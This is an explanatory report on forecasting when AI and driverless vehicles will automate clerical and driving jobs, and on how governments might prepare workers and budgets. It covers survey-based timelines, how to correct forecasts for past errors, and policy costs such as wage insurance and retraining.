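In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a much more alarming forecast, saying that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. IBTimes UK's *'Sugarcoating the Risk'* contrasts this with the view of Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, who wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. The two forecasts are compatible, because Amodei's period runs until May 2030 and McCrory's ends in July 2027.

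McCrory (2026) also points out in *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* that AI doesn't systematically handle every task in any job. That is good evidence against Suleyman's date if he meant that companies would have automated the work by then. It is weaker evidence about employment, since an insurer can manage with half as many clerks once AI does half their work.

Suleyman's forecast is hard to score because he does not define "most tasks" or specify whether companies must be using AI for them. AI executives see unreleased models, so their views on what AI can do are worth considering. They know less about how quickly an insurer will reorganize its claims department, and they benefit when customers and investors expect rapid change.

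### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, publishes some of the earliest forecast dates and explains its methods in detail. Its scenario "AI 2027" appeared in April 2025. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the group had moved the likely arrival of general AI to between 2029 and 2032. The group then began to move its forecasts earlier again, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed one member's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a small further change.

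The November update was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI is helping with the research. Extending this trend in several ways gave dates for the AI researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028.

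In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave such a speed-up less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. A model that missed so badly over three months is a weak basis for forecasting the next twelve, although its error was to predict progress that was too slow. The group also wants companies to pause developing advanced AI, and early dates support that case. But it moved its dates later in February when progress fell short, so it does not simply choose the most alarming answer.

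AI that can do all white-collar work can also do routine office work, such as processing claims. Anyone who accepts the group's range should therefore think AI is at least as likely to be able to do routine office work before 2028 as to be able to do all white-collar work by then. This is only a forecast of what AI will be able to do, and widespread use could come later. If AI could do routine office work by the end of 2027, and clerks then lost their jobs as quickly as film processors did, clerical employment would halve around the end of 2032.

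### All tasks and all occupations

A survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts shows how much the wording of a question can affect forecasts. The group asked in some questions when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and in others when they would be able to do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives median dates of 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations.

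An occupation is made up of tasks, so the forecast dates for automating tasks and occupations should be close together. Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap by saying that automating occupations also requires economic deployment. But the survey told respondents to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. The wording probably explains most of the gap, because "task" may suggest something short and well defined, such as checking a policy number, while "occupation" may bring to mind a surgeon or a priest.

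Neither date is very stable. The previous survey, a year earlier, gave 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so the date for occupations moved by 48 years. Sarma and colleagues also report that different framings of the same definition can shift answers by 10 to 15 years, so two surveys with different questions may give dates ten years apart even if their respondents agree.

### Why the dates run from 2027 to mid-century

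The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions of automation. Suleyman's is about most white-collar tasks, while LEAP's is about AI outperforming professionals in every non-physical occupation. Someone could expect the first in 2027 and the second in 2050 without contradiction. Metaculus' forecasts are about employment, which could fall slowly even if Suleyman is right about what AI can do.

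People also disagree about AI itself. The AI Futures Project expects AI to speed up AI research, which would produce still better AI. Most economists in Karger and colleagues' study thought such rapid progress unlikely. Better definitions would not settle this. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

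Forecasts can also differ because people expect different delays between AI becoming capable of a job and its widespread use. According to KMUW's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, expects AI to keep improving very fast but to spread through the economy more slowly than people think. Someone with Clark's view could agree with the AI Futures Project's capability date and still expect most claims clerks to be at work in 2030.

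Incentives explain some of the remaining differences between forecasts. AI companies gain from excitement about their products, and employers gain from reassuring their staff. Experts on panels have less at stake, but also less reason to be accurate. Karger and colleagues paid respondents by the hour and gave prizes for the best written reasoning, because nobody could yet score the forecasts.

The published dates describe different events, so averaging them would be a mistake. It is better to use each source for the step it covers best. For the capability date, a forecaster can start with METR's measurements and an employer's own tests, then use the AI Futures Project's forecast as an early estimate and LEAP's as a late one. Employers' plans and the history of other technologies help estimate the delay after that date. The forecaster can then check the resulting employment forecast against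 Metaculus.

Agreement between sources also counts for less when they share researchers or evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP and helped run Karger and colleagues' study, and several researchers worked on both. Many forecasters rely on METR's measurements, so if METR's tasks are a poor guide to office work, several forecasts that seem to support one another will all be wrong. Older forecasts can also miss recent evidence. Karger and colleagues' respondents had finished by February 2026, nine months before the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to change its view.

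### Mixing scenarios

A forecaster who cannot choose between scenarios can give each a probability, multiply it by the employment change in that scenario, and add the results. Anthropic's scenarios provide the employment changes but no probabilities. Karger and colleagues' economists gave 39, 47 and 14 percent to slow, moderate and rapid progress. Using these for Anthropic's three scenarios, and treating the modest one as no change, gives an average change in cognitive employment by 2030 of

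0.39 × 0 + 0.47 × (−3.9) + 0.14 × (−21.5) ≈ −4.8 percent.

The match is imperfect because the economists were judging what AI would be able to do, while Anthropic's scenarios also include how widely employers use it. To allow for slow adoption, the second row of the table below moves half the probability of each faster scenario one step to the left. The third row is for someone who thinks the AI Futures Project is about right and expects little delay. The spread is the standard deviation, a measure of how far outcomes typically lie from the average.

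| | Modest (0%) | Substantial (−3.9%) | Extreme (−21.5%) | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Economists' probabilities** | 39% | 47% | 14% | −4.8% | 7.0 points |
| **Slower adoption** | 62.5% | 30.5% | 7% | −2.7% | 5.5 points |
| **Fast AI, little delay** | 15% | 35% | 50% | −12.1% | 9.5 points |

The economists' probabilities give an average fall in employment of about 5 percent, but that figure is misleading alone because there is an 86 percent chance of a smaller fall and a 14 percent chance of a fall more than four times as large as the average. The extreme scenario contributes 3.0 of the 4.8 percentage points, so the forecast depends mostly on the probability that is hardest to estimate. The spread is also wider than the table shows, because employment in each scenario is uncertain.

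Clerks would probably lose more than other cognitive workers. If they make up a tenth of all American workers and suffer half of the job losses in cognitive occupations, clerical employment would fall by about 12 percent in the substantial scenario and by about two-thirds in the extreme one. The economists' probabilities for the scenarios would then imply an average fall of 15 percent by 2030 and a one in seven chance that more than half of clerical jobs disappear.

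## Correcting a forecast by the record of earlier ones

In 2017 one group of analysts expected shared driverless cars to cover 95 percent of American passenger miles by 2030, and another expected them to cover about a quarter of all miles. Both forecasts will prove far too high. In spring 2026, by contrast, before a survey of a panel of experts had closed, AI almost reached a level that the panel had forecast for December. A forecaster can use past errors like these to correct new forecasts, but needs to know whether each kind of forecast tends to predict change too early or too late.

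### Three forecasts from 2017

The most extreme forecast came from Arbib and Seba (2017), in *Rethinking Transportation 2020-2030*, a report for the think tank RethinkX. They assumed that regulators would widely approve driverless cars in 2021. Robotaxi rides would then cost a quarter to a tenth as much per mile as buying a new car. As people gave up their cars, gas stations and repair shops would close, making car ownership more expensive and pushing still more people to switch. Within ten years of approval, robotaxis would provide 95 percent of passenger miles. The country would need about 26 million robotaxis for this, but Waymo and Tesla have about 5,000.

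Arbib and Seba's forecast was too fast, even if widespread approval came later than 2021 and the ten years have barely started. They also expected robotaxis to overtake private cars in the densest and most expensive cities within about three years of approval. San Francisco's local approval came in August 2023, when California let Waymo expand its paid service there. Three years later, Waymo had about 15 percent of the city's ride-hailing bookings by value, and ride-hailing is itself a small part of traffic.

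BCG's *By 2030, 25% of Miles Driven in US Could Be in Shared* (2017) forecast 800 to 925 billion driverless miles a year by 2030, which the consulting firm called a conservative estimate. BCG surveyed more than 6,000 consumers, modeled traffic in over 100 cities and counted only cities with more than a million people. It expected the shift to driverless cars to begin by the early 2020s, which was about right, but it badly overestimated the growth that would follow. Waymo drove about 51 million driverless miles in the second quarter of 2026, or roughly 200 million a year. To reach 800 billion in 2030, driverless mileage would have to grow 4,000-fold, doubling every four months for four years.

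Strategy&'s *Digital Auto Report 2017* forecast that self-driving vehicles would account for 42 percent of European mileage by 2030, but robotaxi services there have only just begun.

These analysts modeled costs and demand in detail but took the technology almost for granted. A BCG partner said that "the technology exists", and Arbib and Seba wrote that the level of autonomy in use would depend on "regulation, not technological capability". The date in each forecast therefore rested on a guess about when the cars would be ready, and modeling costs and demand could not improve that guess. The forecasts seemed to support one another, but they shared the same weak assumption. By 2025 BCG had become far more cautious, and its paper with the World Economic Forum forecast that only about 4 percent of new personal cars would have Level 4 features by 2035.

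### Elon Musk's promises

Musk has given dates for self-driving Teslas since 2013, when he expected the cars to drive 90 percent of miles by themselves within three years. Every year from 2020 to 2023, he said Tesla would achieve full self-driving, or something close to it, by the end of that year. Each was much the same promise with a new date, so the four mistakes were not independent.

| Made | Promise | Outcome |
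|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | About 1,300 in late 2026 |
| January 2025 | Unsupervised paid service in Austin in June 2025 | Began on time with safety monitors aboard; first cars without them in January 2026 |
| July 2025 | Service for half the US population by the end of 2025 | Two areas, with staff in every car |
| Late 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year | About 420 in all of Texas in early September 2026 |
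| January 2026 | Dozens of major cities by the end of 2026 | Driverless service in eight by mid-November |

Texas had authorized 811 Teslas for driverless operation by late October 2026, so the statewide total passed 500 about nine or ten months after the date by which Musk had said Austin alone would reach that number. If a car counts as driverless only with no monitor aboard, the Austin launch was about seven months late. Tesla has kept some narrow promises, such as starting Cybercab production in April 2026, though production was very slow.

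Musk's forecasts now miss by months rather than years, at least for first launches. His dates for large fleets and national coverage are still much too early. A forecaster could treat Musk's launch dates as the earliest plausible ones and should give very little weight to his figures for scale.

### How fast McKinsey's dates slip

A repeated survey is more useful than a single missed forecast because it shows how far the expected date moves as time passes. McKinsey has surveyed industry leaders about autonomous vehicles every two years. *What's next for autonomous vehicles?* reports the first results, from 75 executives, and *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* reports the second.

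| Survey | Robotaxis at large scale | Driverless trucks | Average slip since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2021** | 2026 or later | 2026 or later | |
| **2023** | by 2030 | 2028–2031 | 2–3 years |
| **2025** | 2030 | 2032 | 1–2 years |

The average also covers other uses, such as private cars on highways. The surveys were two years apart, so the forecast dates moved later by an average of 1 to 1.5 years for each year that passed up to 2023, and by 0.5 to 1 year after that. An event stays equally far away when its forecast date moves one year later every year, so up to 2023 driverless vehicles were on average getting no closer, and were perhaps getting further away.

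The robotaxi date itself moved less in the second period. McKinsey now gives the 2023 answer as 2029, so the date slipped one year in two. If a date keeps slipping by s years per year, a stated wait of W years will really take

W / (1 − s).

In 2025, large-scale robotaxis were forecast to be five years away. With s = 0.5, they would take ten years, until 2035. The forecast date would be 2031 in the 2027 survey and 2032 in the 2029 survey, and it would keep slipping by half a year each year until 2035. With s = 0.75, the middle of the recent range for all uses, the wait would be 20 years.

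Assuming a constant slip is probably too pessimistic for robotaxis, because the average slip fell from about 2.5 years to 1.5 between surveys. If slips keep shrinking at that rate, each to 60 percent of the one before, the latest one-year slip in the robotaxi date will be followed by slips of 0.6 years, 0.36 years and so on, which add up to 1.5 years. That would put large-scale robotaxis in 2031 or 2032.

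Other findings also suggest smaller slips. In 2021 and 2023, about 60 percent of respondents named regulation as the biggest obstacle, but respondents in 2025 ranked high costs first, which McKinsey takes as a sign that the industry is moving from development to deployment. Between the last two surveys, estimated development costs rose only slightly for robotaxis but by 50 to 60 percent for trucks, so the truck date needs a larger correction.

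Two slips are not much data, and the surveys never define "large scale". A reasonable correction would move the robotaxi date from 2030 to about 2032 and keep 2035 within the range.

### S&P's cautious outlook

By 2023 the missed dates had made some forecasters much more cautious. S&P Global Mobility expected that for the next decade, driverless technology would be limited to robotaxi fleets in small, well-tested areas, and that systems in private cars would still need some involvement from the driver. The forecast for private cars could prove wrong this month if Tesla delivers its first Cybercabs to private buyers, because the Cybercab has no steering wheel.

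The robotaxi part of S&P Global Mobility's forecast is harder to judge. Robotaxis still run only within tested areas, as S&P expected, but Waymo alone now serves 15 American cities. S&P did not expect robotaxis to become "widespread and broadly accessible" by 2033, and people could disagree for years about whether they have.

The company's figures allow for much more growth than the wording of its outlook suggests. It expected worldwide sales of robotaxis and similar vehicles to stay below 800,000 in 2035. If operators are buying about 5,000 a year now, sales could double every 15 months and not reach that number until 2035. Services have appeared in new cities sooner than the outlook predicted, but nothing so far shows that its 2035 figure is too low.

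### LEAP's forecast for the end of 2026

Forecasts of AI's ability at software have more clearly been too late. In its spring 2026 survey, LEAP asked what length of software task AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, a measure called the 80 percent time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes three days before the survey closed. The horizon is now roughly 10 or 11 hours, about three times the experts' median.

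The experts had been given a baseline of 1.5 hours. Going from there to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as in METR's original long-run trend. Extending that trend was sensible, but the baseline was out of date because Anthropic already had a model with twice the horizon, whose score METR had not yet published. Growth after that was also faster than the old trend.

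The experts predicted an eight-hour horizon in 2030, which was probably four years too late. Superforecasters were closer, with a median of 2028, while the public's median was 2037.

LEAP's experts were much too optimistic about robotaxis in 2027, but they expected progress in software to come later than it did. Shifting all of the panel's forecasts by the same number of years would therefore improve one set and make the other less accurate.

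### The Riemann hypothesis and the two-year rule

LEAP participants also estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems in 2000, and only one had been solved by the time of the survey. The median estimate was 20.4 percent among experts and 20.5 percent among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

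On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about the distribution of prime numbers, after about six weeks of work with Claude. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes a proof of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. An OpenAI model had proved a weaker version in October, and the mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that the full result was "several orders of magnitude more shocking". Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports that on the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster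 also posted a paper on a second Millennium problem, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

The LEAP question could still resolve as "no". A problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute recognizes the solution. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. If a journal takes until 2029 to publish the Riemann proof, the institute cannot recognize it by the end of 2030. The institute took seven years to recognize the solution of the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved earlier. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, says that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute has not decided whether to award the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its* (2026).

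Dan Mayland, the superforecaster whose robotaxi forecast did well, noticed the two-year rule and gave only a 2 percent probability for 2027. That forecast will almost certainly score well, although AI did the mathematics more than a year before the deadline. He gave 40 percent for 2030 and thought the rules might explain why other panelists gave lower probabilities. For example, a panelist who saw a 40 percent chance of a proof in time, and a 50 percent chance that the institute would then recognize it before the deadline, would have answered 20 percent. Reading that answer as a forecast of AI's ability would understate the panelist's estimate by half.

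One surprising event does not show that a 20 percent forecast was wrong, since events with that probability should happen one time in five. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better. If the question resolves as "yes", 20.4 percent will score 0.63 and Mayland's 40 percent will score 0.36. Distinguishing skill from luck takes many such questions. The time horizon result is stronger evidence that the panel underestimated AI, because the panel's number was far off.

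### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

In their 2013 paper, Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American employment was in occupations with at least a 70 percent probability of being automatable. Many people remember this as a stronger claim, a forecast that almost half of American jobs would disappear. With a group of machine-learning researchers, Frey and Osborne judged by hand whether 70 occupations could be automated, then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702 occupations, based on nine features such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They did not specify a period for the automation but suggested perhaps a decade or two, so that time has not yet fully passed.

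The jobs that "The Future of Employment" (2013) rated most at risk of automation have fared very differently. Telemarketers and data entry keyers, both rated at 99 percent, have become much less common. Photographic process workers, also at 99 percent, have declined steeply, but part of that decline came before the paper appeared. Heavy-truck drivers were rated at 79 percent, yet the United States has more of them than in 2013. The scores were a fair guide to which clerical jobs would shrink, but a poor guide to how fast any job would.

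The low scores look worse today. Frey and Osborne gave mathematicians about a 5 percent chance of being automatable and developers of software applications about 4 percent, because they treated originality as a barrier to automation. Thirteen years later, AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis and writes most of the code at leading AI companies, while almost every truck still has a driver. A forecaster relying on these scores would have expected the opposite order. Neither occupation has disappeared, but the reason for thinking them safe largely no longer holds.

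### Whether office work will be late because driving was

Automating office work has a lot in common with automating driving, but that doesn't establish that it will also arrive later than forecast. Rare cases cause much of the difficulty in both, such as a school bus with its lights flashing or a claim from a customer with two overlapping policies. Demonstrations also mislead people in both. A car that completes a filmed trip can fail on the next one, and AI that writes an excellent report may be unable to publish it on a website.

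But the delay in driving had specific causes, and most of them are weaker in office work.

| | Driving | Routine office work |
|---|---|---|
| **A rare case** | The car must respond within seconds | The software can leave it for a clerk |
| **Cost of an error** | Possibly a death | Usually money, but sometimes a wrongly refused benefit |
| **A second attempt** | Impossible after a collision | Easy until the payment or letter goes out |
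| **Hardware** | A new or modified vehicle | The employer's existing computers |
| **Permission** | State or city rules for the vehicle | Often none in advance, though the employer stays liable |

The ability to leave hard cases to a person matters most. An insurer can let software settle the easiest third of claims this year and another third later, whereas a robotaxi has to complete whole trips from the start. Software can also process a claim twice and send it to a clerk if the answers differ, but a model often makes the same mistake twice, and this check misses those errors.

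The record so far also counts against the analogy. Google announced its self-driving Priuses in 2010, and 16 years later driverless cars provide about 0.7 percent of American ride-hailing trips. Less than four years after ChatGPT's release, AI was resolving 9 percent of customer support conversations without a person, by Cresta's count. That figure may be too high, and companies were using simpler chatbots long before ChatGPT. But even if the true figure is only 2 percent, automation has spread much faster in customer support than it did in driving.

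The analogy with driving fits some office tasks better than others. It fits deciding a large injury claim, where an error can do serious harm and a regulator or court may want a person to answer for it, but not changing a customer's address. The late arrival of driverless cars is also weak evidence about what AI will be able to do in offices, though somewhat better evidence about how soon clerks' jobs will go. Call center employment has fallen by only about 2 percent a year, even though AI can already handle many of the conversations.

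### Rules for correcting a date

1. Find the assumption that fixes the date. In the 2017 forecasts it was the readiness of the cars, and no amount of detail about fares could make up for an error there.
2. Judge a source separately on each subject. LEAP's experts were too early on robotaxis and too late on software.
3. Bring the baseline up to date before extending a trend, and allow for results that nobody has published yet.
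4. Correct the remaining wait by a ratio instead of adding a fixed number of years. An error of two years is small for a forecast 20 years ahead and enormous for one six months ahead.
5. Separate the event from its official recognition, as in the case of the Millennium problems.
6. Don't correct twice. Forecasters who have already moved their dates because of earlier misses, as BCG has, need a smaller adjustment.
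7. If past errors run in both directions, widen the range and leave the middle alone.

Famous misses are also a biased sample, because people remember forecasts like RethinkX's and forget the ones that were roughly right. A correction based only on famous misses will be too large.

The forecast that Anson Ho of Epoch AI published in February 2026 is a good one to correct, because it concerns a whole piece of routine office work. Ho gave AI an even chance of moving a finished article onto two websites unaided by about mid-2028, a wait of 28 months. The best available record is LEAP's. Its experts expected time horizons to double about every seven months, and METR has since measured a doubling time of 3.6 months, so progress took about half as long as they expected. Halving Ho's wait gives

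28 × 0.5 = 14 months,

or April 2027.

That is probably too early. The LEAP record concerns software tasks, while Ho's task involves operating websites, where horizons have been doubling only about every six months. In Epoch AI's tests this fall, no model did the staff's work to the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A forecaster who gave the software record half weight would multiply the wait by 0.75, halfway between 0.5 and 1 (no correction). The wait would then be 21 months, moving the even-odds date from mid-2028 to about November 2027. Mid-2028 should stay well within the range, because the size of the correction depends on a single survey question. Estimating when most publishers will hand this job to AI would require a separate forecast, and the record mostly supports later dates for adoption.

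## Preparing workers and public budgets before the date is known

Even a corrected forecast gives a range of several years for when large numbers of clerks or drivers might lose their jobs, and some ways of helping them take as long to set up. A government has to decide what to start now, what to keep ready and what to leave until the evidence is clearer.

### Lead times

Benefit reform has been the slowest. In October 2023, Senators Ron Wyden and Michael Bennet proposed extra weeks of unemployment benefits whenever national unemployment exceeded 6.5 percent (Ballotpedia, *U.S. senators introduce bill seeking changes to unemployment insurance program (2023)*). Three years later, Wyden introduced another bill to extend benefits, this time to protect against AI job losses (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Congress has passed neither bill.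 Bipartisan commissions have recommended basic improvements to unemployment insurance since 1980, as the workers' advocacy group NELP points out in *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss*.

California's governor signed a law on AI layoffs on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures*. The state will publish quarterly totals, so the first could appear in spring 2027. Analysts will then need at least another year of figures to tell a trend from a seasonal change.

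The consulting firm McKinsey expects much of the job growth to be in healthcare, construction and management. Becoming a registered nurse usually takes two to four years of training, and an electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five. A claims clerk who wants to work as a nurse by the end of 2030 may have to enroll before knowing whether AI will take over claims work.

### Two years early or two years late

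A state can compare the cost of preparing too early with the cost of preparing too late. Imagine a state with 12,500 claims clerks. In the extreme scenario from Anthropic's economic model, about two-thirds of clerical jobs could disappear by 2030, or roughly a quarter each year. If 15 percent of clerks leave each year anyway, employers would lay off about 2,000 in the first two years.

*Is a Driverless Future Also Jobless?* (Groshen, MacDuffie and colleagues, 2019) estimates that a driver who loses a job to automation loses $80,000 to $120,000 in lifetime earnings. Clerks may lose a similar amount. If training and help with finding work reduced this loss by $30,000 and cost $10,000 per person, the net gain would be $20,000 per person. Starting the program two years late would lose $40 million if 2,000 clerks missed out. Starting it two years early would waste $12 million if the state paid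 trainers and placement staff $6 million a year to wait.

Let p be the chance that the layoffs will be under way when the program is ready. Starting now pays if

p × 40 > (1 − p) × 12,

which means p > 12 / 52, or about 23 percent. In general, the threshold is the cost of being early divided by the sum of the two costs.

| | Cost of being early | Cost of being late | Start now if the chance exceeds |
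|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass the law and update the software, but hire nobody yet** | $2 million | $40 million | 5% |
| **Keep trainers and placement staff ready** | $12 million | $40 million | 23% |
| **Keep staff ready, but the help is worth only $5,000 per clerk** | $12 million | $10 million | 55% |

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance. Someone who accepts that figure for the extreme scenario should pass the law now but wait to hire trainers. Someone who thinks the AI Futures Project is about right and gives the extreme scenario a 50 percent chance should also hire trainers now. But if the training works badly, even a 50 percent chance is too low to justify keeping staff ready, so evidence about whether a program works can matter as much as a better forecast of the date.

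Retraining every clerk in advance would be a mistake however likely the layoffs are. It would cost $125 million but save clerks about $94 million, because employers would lay off only about 3,100 of them by 2030. The calculation also assumes that the layoffs come eventually. If they never do, the standby staff will cost $6 million a year until somebody ends the program, so the law should include an expiry date.

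### Which workers could move most easily

Two clerks whose jobs are equally exposed to AI can face very different losses. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored 356 occupations on how well their workers could cope with losing a job. The score gives equal weight to savings, how well the workers' skills fit other occupations, the density of the local job market, and the share of workers aged 55 or older, which lowers the score. A score of 30 means the average worker in the occupation is better placed to cope than 30 percent of American workers.

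| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Secretaries and administrative assistants (general)** | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| **General office clerks** | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| **Insurance claims and policy clerks** | 54% | 30 | 229,000 |
| **Financial and investment analysts** | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| **Web and digital interface designers** | 68% | 100 | 111,000 |

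Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million have above-average adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, most of them in clerical and administrative jobs. These 6.1 million workers make up 4.2 percent of the workforce, and their share is highest in college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices employ many clerks.

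A program that helped only these 6.1 million people would exclude claims clerks, who score just above the cutoff. It would also treat a secretary with large savings the same as one with none, because the scores are averages for whole occupations. Occupation is useful for deciding where to put training centers, but a person's own savings and age are better guides to how much help they need.

In McKinsey's *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers (range 6 to 16 million) may need a new occupation over the next decade. They think automation could remove work equivalent to 36 million jobs while growth creates more than 40 million, so their main concern is whether workers can move from the lost jobs to the new ones. Only about one in seven has a direct route into a growing occupation that needs little retraining and pays at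 least as much. Almost half face large skill gaps, lower pay or extra credential requirements.

Roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. Some of these requirements are set by law, but others are preferences that employers could drop on their own. Reviewing the requirements is one of the cheapest ways to prepare, and it would help workers even if AI spread slowly.

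### Drivers

Groshen and colleagues simulated four ways that driverless vehicles might spread, combining personal or fleet-owned cars with slow or fast adoption of driverless trucks. They estimated the share of each occupation at risk, subtracted people who would leave anyway, and used government surveys of laid-off workers to predict how long the rest would be without work. They projected that 1.3 to 2.3 million people would lose their jobs over 30 years. The increase in the national unemployment rate would peak between the late 2040s and early 2050s, at only 0.06 to 0.13 percentage points.

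Their estimate includes some people who do not drive for a living, such as car insurance adjusters and mechanics. This is reasonable, because cars that crash less lead to fewer claims and repairs. A claims clerk could therefore lose work to driverless cars as well as to office software.

Taxi and ride-hailing drivers will probably be affected decades before the peak in that simulation. If driverless services provide 9 percent of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, the central projection given earlier, they will provide about 8.6 million rides a week at today's volume. At 75 rides a week each, that is the work of about 115,000 full-time drivers. The range of 3 to 30 percent gives roughly 40,000 to 380,000. The number of drivers needed would fall by less if cheaper rides attracted more passengers. Many ride-hailing drivers work part-time, so more people than these figures suggest would lose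 some of their income.

These drivers are hard to help through existing programs because most are independent contractors, who generally cannot claim regular unemployment benefits and get no layoff notice when ride requests stop. Wyden's 2026 bill would cover more kinds of workers.

Truck drivers have more time to prepare, since almost every truck still has a driver. In the slow trucking scenario, moving from driver assistance to trucks that need no driver takes about 30 years, long enough for many drivers to retire. Groshen and colleagues oppose protecting jobs by delaying driverless vehicles, because a delay would also postpone the benefits. They would rather use the time before driverless vehicles are widespread to retrain workers and improve labor statistics.

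### Longer benefits

Unemployment benefits in most states last up to 26 weeks. Extending them mainly protects people's living standards and does little to get them better jobs. In the studies Manning and Aguirre review, nine more weeks of benefits in Austria raised pay in the next job by 0.5 percent, while longer benefits in Germany lowered it. Severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search longer but did not noticeably raise their wages.

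In *The limited macroeconomic effects of unemployment benefit extensions*, Chodorow-Reich and Karabarbounis found that longer benefits had only a small effect on unemployment, despite the common worry that they make people less eager to find work. They compared states whose economies were in similar condition, some of which had extended benefits because early official figures overstated their unemployment.

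During the pandemic, the United States paid $900 billion for nearly 1.6 billion weeks of unemployment benefits, according to AEI, a think tank that opposes automatic extensions. That is about $560 a week, including special supplements. At that rate, another 26 weeks would cost about $14,600 for each person who used them all, or $14.6 billion for a million people.

### Wage insurance and retraining

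Wage insurance covers part of the lost pay when someone takes a worse-paid job. A federal program for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade paid those aged 50 and over half the gap for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. A clerk who went from $50,000 a year to $40,000 would have received $5,000 a year, reaching the limit after two years. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and below the age limit. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and the program paid for itself. This is the most promising evidence for any of these measures, but it comes from a period when other employers were still hiring, and wage insurance does not help a clerk who cannot find any job.

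Retraining results vary widely by program. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of American programs that train people for a particular industry, and found earnings gains of 12 to 34 percent. But the programs screened for applicants who seemed likely to succeed, and most participants were low-wage workers rather than experienced clerks. A state that enrolls everyone an insurer lays off should not expect the same gains.

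The most suitable help also depends on a worker's age. Manning and Aguirre cite a finding that Americans aged 55 to 64 who lose their jobs are 16 percentage points less likely to find another than those aged 35 to 44. A 60-year-old clerk also has fewer years to earn back the cost of training. Wage insurance will often suit that clerk better, while a 30-year-old may gain more from a nursing course.

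Aid for workers displaced by trade also failed many of them. Economic Security Project's *Shaping Markets* concludes from this that help has to match the scale of the losses, arrive quickly and leave people some choice.

### Work-sharing and entry-level jobs

Work-sharing spreads a cut in hours over the whole staff. If an insurer needs 20 percent less work from 100 clerks, it can cut everyone's week by a fifth instead of dismissing 20 people, and the state pays each clerk a fifth of a normal unemployment benefit.

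Work-sharing best suits a temporary drop in demand, because otherwise the state could end up subsidizing jobs that won't return. With AI, it could still give employers time to shrink through attrition. If 15 percent of clerks leave each year and the insurer replaces none of them, it will be down to 80 clerks after about 16 months, and the rest can return to full hours. Until then, the state would pay the equivalent of about 690 full weeks of benefits. Laying off 20 people at once would cost the state at most 520 weeks of benefits, but could cost those people $2 million in lifetime earnings.

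However, this protects existing clerks by hiring nobody for 16 months, and young workers in exposed occupations have already fared worst. Governments could subsidize junior hires, but most of the money might pay for hires that employers would have made anyway. Suppose insurers would hire 81 juniors without a subsidy and 90 with a subsidy of $5,000 per hire. The subsidy would cost $450,000 for nine extra jobs, or $50,000 per extra job. A small trial to measure the extra hiring would be a sensible first step, because the cost per extra job depends on it.

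### Taxes when software replaces pay

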